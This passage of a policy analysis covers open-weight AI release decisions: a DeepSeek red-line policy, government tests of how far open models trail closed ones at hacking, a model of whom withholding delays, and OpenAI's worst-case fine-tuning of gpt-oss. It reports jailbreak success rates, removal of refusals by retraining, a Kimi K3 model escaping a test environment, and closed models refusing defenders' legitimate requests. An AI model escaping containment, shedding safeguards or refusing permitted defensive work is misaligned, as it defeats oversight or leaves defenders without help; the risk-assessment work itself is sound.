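DeepSeek first considers offering Heron as a hosted service. With the filters on, Heron refuses nearly all the dangerous biology questions in the tests, so the company launches it through the API. DeepSeek then considers releasing the weights, for which the filters don't count as a safeguard. That release requires a red-line analysis for both cyberattacks and biology, and the biology analysis has to show a safety margin.

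For example, the biological red line might be crossed when a small group with undergraduate training, running its own copy of the model, gets enough help to complete eight of the ten steps in a safe stand-in for making a pathogen. If such a group completes four steps with Heron in DeepSeek's trial, the analysts record a margin of four steps, and the committee can reasonably approve the release as long as Heron also meets the L2 conditions for cyberattacks.

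If the group completes seven steps, the decision is much harder. Heron is still below the red line, but a different group of testers might have completed eight. The press accounts of the policy give no minimum margin, so the committee has to decide whether one step is enough. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Customers could keep using Heron through the API in the meantime.

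### What outsiders would learn

In its policy, DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model it releases. At a minimum, the card must describe the training data and the model's known limits, state that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, and list the risk areas covered. It must also summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release decision.

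That is more than many open-weight developers publish. But the list does not include the model's level in each area or the size of any safety margin, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek did not commit to publishing its full analyses of the margin. The card for Heron might state that the biological risk was below the red line by a sufficient margin, and a reader would not know whether that meant four steps or one. Outsiders could run their own tests once they had the weights, but by then the developer could not undo the release.

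Outsiders could learn even less about a model that failed. If the committee refused to publish Heron's weights, they would see only that DeepSeek was offering the model through its API. They might assume that the company wanted to earn more from it, as other companies do with closed models. Governments and other open-weight developers would benefit from knowing that DeepSeek had found a serious biological risk at that level of ability. DeepSeek's committee receives the risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, but none of the press accounts mentions the company telling a government or other developers about them. Chinese law may impose its own reporting duties.

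A policy like this can prevent a dangerous release even if the developer discloses nothing about the danger. The margin would work as disclosure only if DeepSeek showed it to someone outside the company who could question it. DeepSeek could give the full analysis to an evaluator such as Concordia and publish the level and a rough description of the margin. Readers would learn a great deal from a sentence such as "L3 for biology, with novices completing four of ten steps against a limit of eight," and it would not help an attacker.

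DeepSeek took the policy down less than a day after publishing it, according to 观察者网, which noticed the removal on December 4 and worked from copies that people had saved and shared on social media. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current on December 5, without mentioning the removal. As of that date, DeepSeek does not appear to have given a reason or restored the document. It may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering its commitments. Outsiders will find it harder to hold DeepSeek to those commitments while the policy is offline. Before the removal, Liu doubted that companies would keep voluntary safety promises that conflicted with their commercial interests.

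### What other Chinese developers have said

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent both recently announced measures to reduce the ability of their advanced models to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing the weights. These measures change a model before publication, whereas DeepSeek's policy mainly determines whether to publish it. Outsiders can check the result by downloading the model and testing it.

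However, defenders lose the ability too, and skilled attackers may be able to restore it. Methods for erasing selected knowledge or behaviour from a trained model are known as "unlearning". Özcan and colleagues note that researchers still don't know whether unlearning can withstand someone deliberately retraining the model. A company that relies on unlearning should therefore publish test results from before and after an attempt to undo it.

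DeepSeek's policy only requires it to consider releasing a model in stages. Z.AI went further by actually releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model escaped from a test environment, which is some evidence of how the model behaves but not of how Moonshot decides whether to publish weights.

### The problem of a moving reference model

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the committee holds back Heron's weights, and six months later another developer publishes an open model that scores 62 in biology and 75 in cyberattacks. Heron is now weaker than the best open model in every area, so it drops to L1 throughout, although nobody has changed it. DeepSeek could then publish it after a standard assessment.

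This makes some sense. Attackers could already download the stronger model, so withholding Heron would protect few people, and the EU makes a similar allowance for models comparable to one already on the market. But the rule lets the least careful developer lower the requirements for everyone else. If the other company published its model without testing it, DeepSeek would relax its own standard because of a decision nobody had justified.

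Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the best open model gives a novice a 2% chance of carrying out a biological attack, and each of the next ten open models raises that chance by a tenth:

2% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2%

None of the ten raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point, so each might look acceptable compared with the one before. Together they make success more than two and a half times as likely.

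L1 releases could still cause this increase because the tests are imprecise, even though each release has to be weaker than a model that is already available. A model that is two points stronger than the best open one might score a point lower in a given test, and a company that wants to publish has little reason to repeat the test. Even a weaker model can add to the risk if it runs on cheaper hardware, because more people can then use it.

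The comparison with closed models has a different flaw, which is that it can underestimate them. DeepSeek can test its own model without filters, but it can test a competitor's closed model only through an API with safeguards in place. A closed model that refuses to answer dangerous questions will seem less capable than it is. The frontier as a whole will also seem less capable when companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Both errors lower the threshold for L3, which makes DeepSeek's policy stricter than intended. These errors are safer than the ones at L1, but they could lead DeepSeek to withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

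Supporters of the policy could reply that the red lines are fixed. If the red line in the example were a 5% chance of success, the ninth new model would bring the chance to 4.7% and the tenth would cross the line, even if it added little. According to 程, DeepSeek's risk estimates also have to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each model to a risk. On paper, this requirement directly addresses the problem of small steps. It would matter most if the committee were willing to refuse a model whose marginal contribution was tiny.

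The reply is convincing for L2 and L3, where DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis, but less so for L1, where the policy, as the press describes it, doesn't require one. Suppose another developer publishes an open model that gives novices an 8% chance. A DeepSeek model that gives them 7% is over the red line but weaker than the best open model, so it counts as L1. The company's general rule against releases with unacceptable risk would still apply, but nobody would have to compare the model with the red line. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for every open release whenever the best available open model is near or above the line.

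## How long closed models stay ahead, and whom withholding delays

A warning about a dangerous capability is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. If open-weight models match closed ones after a few months, defenders can learn from a frontier developer's report roughly what anyone will soon be able to download. The case for putting disclosure duties on the largest developers assumes that defenders can act within those months.

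A short gap also supports the case for leaving open models alone, because a company gains little by withholding its weights if a competitor soon publishes an equivalent model. Supporters of stricter proof would set the strictest requirements for the first open model to reach a dangerous capability, so they need to know which capabilities open models already have. The argument for equal duties depends least on the gap, since its supporters would have every sufficiently capable model tested anyway.

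People also disagree about who benefits from a delay. Withholding a model may delay a hospital's security team longer than it delays a foreign intelligence service.

### The UK estimate of four to seven months

The most detailed public estimate of how long closed models stay ahead is for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each one, AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

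The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

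The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

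AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI has not published the individual results behind the earlier range, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is real.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The test also does not show whether a model stalled because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did not tune the open models to perform their best, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

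The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures leave out labour and everything else an attacker needs, and AISI did not run the open models through their developers' services. Still, for the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though none would be likely to get as far.

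### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published a joint assessment on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Defenders therefore had results from two governments four days before anyone could download the model.

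One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack the software. The most severe exploits let the attacker run any code on the target. The table also includes the American models' ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

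| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the exploit could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested, but it was well behind the closed models. The averages slightly understate the danger, because Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs and an attacker needs to succeed only once. If its true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But in a real network, failed attempts would give the staff more chances to notice the attack.

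Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the network. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on. A criminal who can't get round the filters may therefore have no usable model with a given ability until an open one has it, however long a closed one has existed.

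Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August and claimed that it could handle coding and cybersecurity nearly as well as the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By late September, Anthropic researchers had analysed the released model and concluded that it could build complete exploits on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, about five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

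Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so its account needs checking against others. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That is a somewhat longer lag than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

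The newest measurement, from December 8, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Kimi, whose weights Moonshot published in November, with Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on one of these networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. One extra success in ten could easily be luck, so the two are best treated as equal. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had. Kimi did not refuse any requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

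In July, AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. Open models now appear to have made that jump on roughly the usual schedule, and AISI now says the gap has "broadly held".

### Measures of general ability

Tests of general ability give a similar range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as one released about six months earlier. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Several leading open models were two to six months behind, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days and Kimi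 K3 at 95.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
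| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

It seems reasonable to plan for closed models to stay four to seven months ahead of open models at hacking, though a cautious defender would plan for four. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027.

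These measurements start from the closed model's release, but, as Raschka notes, its developer may have had the capability for some time before that. Suppose a company finds a dangerous capability in January and releases the model in April, and an open model catches up in September. A model report on release day gives defenders five months to prepare, while a confidential report in January would give them eight. The confidential summaries that SB 53 requires could provide part of that extra time.

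### Why the cyber figures don't carry over to biology

AISI tested only hacking and says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. An open model can be close to the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. By contrast, Kimi K3's general scores were near those of the leading models, but its exploits were much weaker. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on the answers of closed models that refuse advanced hacking requests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did far better in virology than on the hardest hacking exercises.

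This work has no comparable measurement for biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI recorded only whether the model answered and how fully. It did not check whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

The gap between closed and open-weight models may be different for biology than for hacking. Hacking is close to ordinary programming, which every developer wants its model to do well, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. Help in a laboratory is harder to test, and developers can try to leave hazardous biology out of the training data, so open-weight models could take longer to catch up in biology. They could also catch up sooner if most of the useful knowledge is in ordinary textbooks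 and papers, which every developer trains on.

Even if closed models led open ones by the same amount of time in biology as in cybersecurity, the lead would help defenders less in biology. A software company can often repair a serious flaw in weeks, so six months' warning may be plenty for the flaws it knows about. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer than that. A government would therefore want earlier warning of a biological capability than of a cyber one, but it currently knows less about how long it would have before open models catch up.

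### Commey's model of who gets delayed

The release dates of open models don't show how long a particular group has to wait for a capability. A spy agency might steal a closed model's weights long before an open equivalent appears, while a small hospital might still be unable to run the open model a year after its release. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models these differences mathematically.

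Commey considers a company that withholds a dual-use AI model from three groups: sophisticated attackers, including state agencies and organised criminals; defenders, the many separate organisations that protect their own systems or maintain software; and casual attackers, who use whatever is free and easy to get. A group denied the model looks for a substitute good enough for the same task. It might steal or copy the model, buy access through an intermediary, or download a foreign alternative.

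The calculation assumes that a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of r per year, so its average wait is 1/r years. The chance that it still has none after t years is exp(−rt). If the company had released the weights, the group would have had the model from the start, so at time t its expected gain from the release is exp(−rt) times the model's usefulness to it.

Commey's rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, release adds:

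- sophisticated attackers: exp(−0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.39
- defenders: exp(−0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.50
- casual attackers with no substitute: exp(−0 × 1) = 1

The difference persists over time.

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

If the company withholds the model for a year, about 61% of sophisticated attackers will have found a substitute, but only half of the defenders will have. This is a more precise form of a common argument for open weights, that restrictions mostly hold back the people who follow them.

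### Why defenders' larger gain does not settle the matter

The comparison of 0.50 with 0.39 leaves out casual attackers, who gain the most. Whether release does more good than harm then depends on how much damage each group does with what it gains. Suppose that a unit of capability in defenders' hands prevents as much harm as a unit in sophisticated attackers' hands causes. Release is then worthwhile after one year only if the harm per unit from casual attackers, h, satisfies:

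0.50 > 0.39 + h × 1, so h < 0.11

Release makes things worse if casual attackers as a group do more than about a ninth as much harm per unit as sophisticated ones. Casual attackers are less skilled but far more numerous, and nobody knows whether they do that much harm.

Trained refusals could change this result, because they deter some casual attackers, though skilled ones can remove them. In the baseline, Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders' work 13% less effective. A developer could measure both effects before publishing.

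The same model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. With these rates, defenders gain more after one year only if the model is at least 78% as useful to them as it is to sophisticated attackers. Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Attackers then gain 0.68 from release and defenders gain 0.61. In another example, defenders rather than attackers have good substitutes, and attackers gain 3.7 times as much as defenders from release.

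Commey also counts the permanence of a release as a separate drawback and includes benefits such as privacy and competition. In the full calculation, the best policy under baseline assumptions is to give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. Immediate release with safeguards scores almost as well, and permanent restriction scores worse.

Commey makes clear that this ranking depends on invented numbers, so it isn't a recommendation. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that each policy was best in some of them. Permanent restriction was best in only 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes had a smaller effect. In this calculation, the best policy depends at least as much on casual criminals as on China and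 other capable adversaries, who are the focus of much of the public argument.

### When another open model arrives

Commey's rates look low given the measured gap. If an equivalent open-weight model arrives after five months on average, that route alone has a rate of 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 per year. After one year, release would add only exp(−2.4) ≈ 0.09.

More importantly, an open model becomes available to everyone on the same day, including casual attackers. Commey's calculation assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which rules out shared events like this. The figure of nearly 1 for casual attackers therefore holds for a single company's decision only until another company publishes something similar. It would hold for longer if every developer withheld models with the same capability. A company deciding alone can reasonably conclude that withholding delays attackers by a few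 months. A government might delay them much longer with rules that bind every developer.

Even when a model's weights are available, many people can't easily use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run Kimi K3, which few hospitals or petty criminals own. They could rent the model from a company that hosts it, but the host might check who they are. For very large models, the true gain in the first months is probably below 1 for both casual attackers and small defenders.

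### Whether early access gives defenders enough time

Anthropic used its lead in spring 2026 to give defenders a head start. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and let selected organisations use it through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable tool in GLM-5.3.

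Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a repair, tested it and installed it. Commey therefore asks how likely selected defenders are to have protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the early-access period ends. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of r, and the period lasts w years, the chance is:

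m ÷ (m + r) × (1 − exp(−(m + r) × w))

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that one side or the other finishes within the period. Suppose defenders take six months on average, so m = 2, and the period is half a year. With Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers:

2 ÷ 2.95 × (1 − exp(−2.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.68 × 0.77 ≈ 0.52

So a six-month head start would be useful only about half the time. The next table shows how this changes if defenders are faster or slower, or if the head start is longer or shorter.

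| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | 4-month period | 6-month period | 1-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 6 months | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 months | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Doubling the early-access period from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 52% to 64%, but halving the time defenders take to deploy protection raises it to 74%. Money and staff for installing repairs may therefore help more than a longer delay. Even a long period helps slow defenders little if attackers are quick. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, and a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time.

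The formula covers only the defenders who get access. If they look after 30% of the systems at risk, a success rate of 0.52 means about 16% of all systems at risk are protected in time. Commey also leaves out repairs that don't work and leaks from the selected organisations, which would lower the figure further. A public warning could reach the defenders of the other 70%, though without the model they would find it harder to identify their own flaws.

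Open-weight developers can also offer early access, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Commey would end the early-access period when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested repairs for the most widely used software, instead of on a fixed date. This makes sense if the developer controls the only model with the capability, but waiting for slow defenders achieves less if a competitor may publish first.

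### What a disclosure duty could measure

Nobody has measured the rates in these calculations. Commey lists six missing quantities, several of which developers or defenders already have in their records.

| Missing quantity | Who could report it |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute | Developers could report thefts and attempts to copy their models, and intelligence agencies may know of others |
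| How long defenders take to get a model they can legally use, and what it costs | Developers that approve applications for access, and the applicants |
| How long defenders take to go from access to working protection | Organisations with early access |
| How many attackers would act only after a public release, and how much harm they would do | Victims, police, security firms and companies that host open models |
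| How much extra protection comes from wider access, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | Software maintainers and bodies that collect reports of flaws |
| How often a closed model's safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long an exception takes | Developers of closed models |

The time from access to protection is probably the easiest to collect. A company that offers early access could require each recipient to record when it received the model, when it found a serious flaw and when most users had the fix. Project Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities would be much better evidence with those dates. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-discovered flaws and pass them to the people who can fix them. It could gather the same dates across companies, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

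Developers of closed models could also count how often their models refuse defenders' requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it first tried leading models through commercial services, which refused requests containing real attack commands. Its staff then used GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. One case does not establish how common such refusals are. If they are frequent, defenders wait longer for a closed model they can use than its release date suggests, which strengthens the case for open weights or an emergency access scheme.

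If only developers had a duty to disclose, much of the relevant information would go unreported. A company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and a closed service's records contain little information about people who would start attacking only if they could download a model. Estimates of casual misuse will have to come mainly from victims and from the firms that investigate attacks.

Developers could report some useful information with almost no effort. Commey suggests recording when a developer announces a model, opens a hosted service and publishes the weights, and when particular groups can actually use them. The developer knows the first three dates. If it also reported when its own tests first found the dangerous capability, a regulator could calculate how much warning defenders had instead of estimating it from public releases.

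Commey also wants developers to state in advance what would make them reconsider a decision to release or withhold a model, such as a new foreign open-weight model or a failure to install promised repairs. The release of GLM-5.3 would then have been a reason for Anthropic to review which defenders still lacked access to Mythos.

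## How much open models add to biological and cyber risk

Knowing how far open models trail closed ones helps defenders plan, but it doesn't show how much worse attacks become when an open model catches up. A model can answer dangerous questions well and still give attackers little that they didn't already have. A regulator that receives a test score therefore also needs to know what attackers could do without the model.

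### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging how much open models add to a particular kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
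4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, including by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could establish on its own that open models increase the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

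Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software flaws as their cybersecurity example. Hackers had tools for this long before language models, so the risk was already substantial. Defenders used the same tools, layered their protections and paid outsiders to report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws, and they expected the models to help defenders too. They concluded that the marginal risk from open models in this case was low.

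This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. By September 2026 that assumption looked weaker. Fasano and colleagues judged that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they thought defenders could also benefit. The organisations in Project Glasswing had by then used a comparable model for months, but most defenders had not. The 2024 cyber analysis needs redoing, and the assumptions Kapoor and colleagues wrote down are a clear place to start.

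The method doesn't always produce results that favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people without editing skills produce them, and users could easily get round the models' safeguards.

The method is a limited guide to releasing a model because it does not weigh the risks of openness against the benefits and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

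### How the baseline changes the answer

The fourth step requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. For example, a developer might ask novices to attempt ten steps of a safe stand-in for making a pathogen and find that they complete six on average with its new open model. It might then repeat the trial with four alternatives to that model.

| Baseline | Steps completed | What the new model adds |
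|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 2 | 4 steps |
| Leading closed model with its safeguards on | 3 | 3 steps |
| Best existing open-weight model | 5 | 1 step |
| Leading closed model with its safeguards off | 8 | Nothing |

The company could truthfully report that its model gets novices through four more steps than a search engine does, or through no more steps than an open model they can already download. The comparison with a search engine measures the effect of AI in general and overstates the effect of this release, because the existing open model already gets novices through five steps. The best existing open model is usually the fairest baseline for deciding whether to publish weights, since attackers would use that model if the company kept its own closed.

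The two results for the closed model differ only in whether attackers can get past its safeguards, and the evidence on this varies by developer. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Anthropic's own tests, simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against its protected models. An equally capable open model adds little if most attackers can already get a closed model's full help, but it adds a great deal for non-experts if only experts can.

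A developer could avoid the problem by reporting all four comparisons. This would take more work than reporting one, but readers could use the baseline that fits the attackers they worry about.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, developers of open models usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a copy that someone has altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and measured the result. Their paper was the first detailed public account of a developer testing how dangerous others could make its open model.

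The team first produced a copy that almost never refused unsafe requests and had lost no general ability. They then gave further copies extra training in biology or hacking. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have, and did not release the altered copies.

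The researchers used the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy as their threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by working round its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

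| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
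| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Refusals are a poor measure of an open model, as the results on written questions about biological threats show. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. The altered copy was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after the team gave it extra training to improve this skill.

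Extra training in hacking made little difference. The team trained the model on 264 easier "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The model then did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from poor planning, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

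The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private computer. On a live network, each attempt might alert somebody. If the chance of that were only 1% each time, the chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed would be:

0.99³⁶⁷ ≈ 2.5%

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

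Later papers don't always report the full conclusion of Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss. Zhang writes that the study concluded the model's release could add new biological capabilities, without mentioning that Wallace and colleagues called the addition small and not a significant advance. Leaving that out makes OpenAI's decision sound more reckless than it was, but reporting only that the model did not advance the frontier would omit the team's view that it might add some capability. Zhang also writes that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge. In the study, the altered copy scored one point above o3 on that test, so Zhang's figure probably refers to a different version of the model.

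The team probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because they did not give those models the same extra training. But they had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for parts of a weapons project.

The choice of o3 as the comparison also matters, because weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 gave OpenAI grounds to say that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, but not that it was far below. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

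### Whether newer open models have had the same test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. No developer appears to have published an equivalent study since, although several newer models went through other tests before their weights became public.

| Model | Who tested it before the weights were public | Did they report training it to be more dangerous? |
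|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, with outside biology tests | Yes, for biology and hacking |
| Kimi K3 | British and American government institutes | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI and selected security partners | No |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two Swiss cybersecurity organisations | No |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | No |

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, says that Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the model's hacking ability. The security team judged that none of the reported findings increased the risk. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for nuclear, biological and chemical protection, also got early access. Outside testers add credibility that OpenAI's mostly internal study lacked, but testing the model as released can't show what it could do after an attacker modified it.

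Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.AI would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In November, Z.AI co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls tests on maliciously retrained copies "a necessary step" before an open release. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, but Z.AI does not appear to have published such tests for the model.

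The results for gpt-oss can't substitute for tests of the leading open models of 2026, which are several times larger. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so an attacker might gain much more by altering the newer models than OpenAI's team did by altering gpt-oss in 2025.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

Most evidence about biological risk comes from written questions, because researchers can test a new model with them in hours. Some of these tests are demanding. For one, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up unpublished methods they had used in the laboratory, which nobody could find online. The team kept 52 procedures and had 12 experts answer a question on each to set a human baseline.

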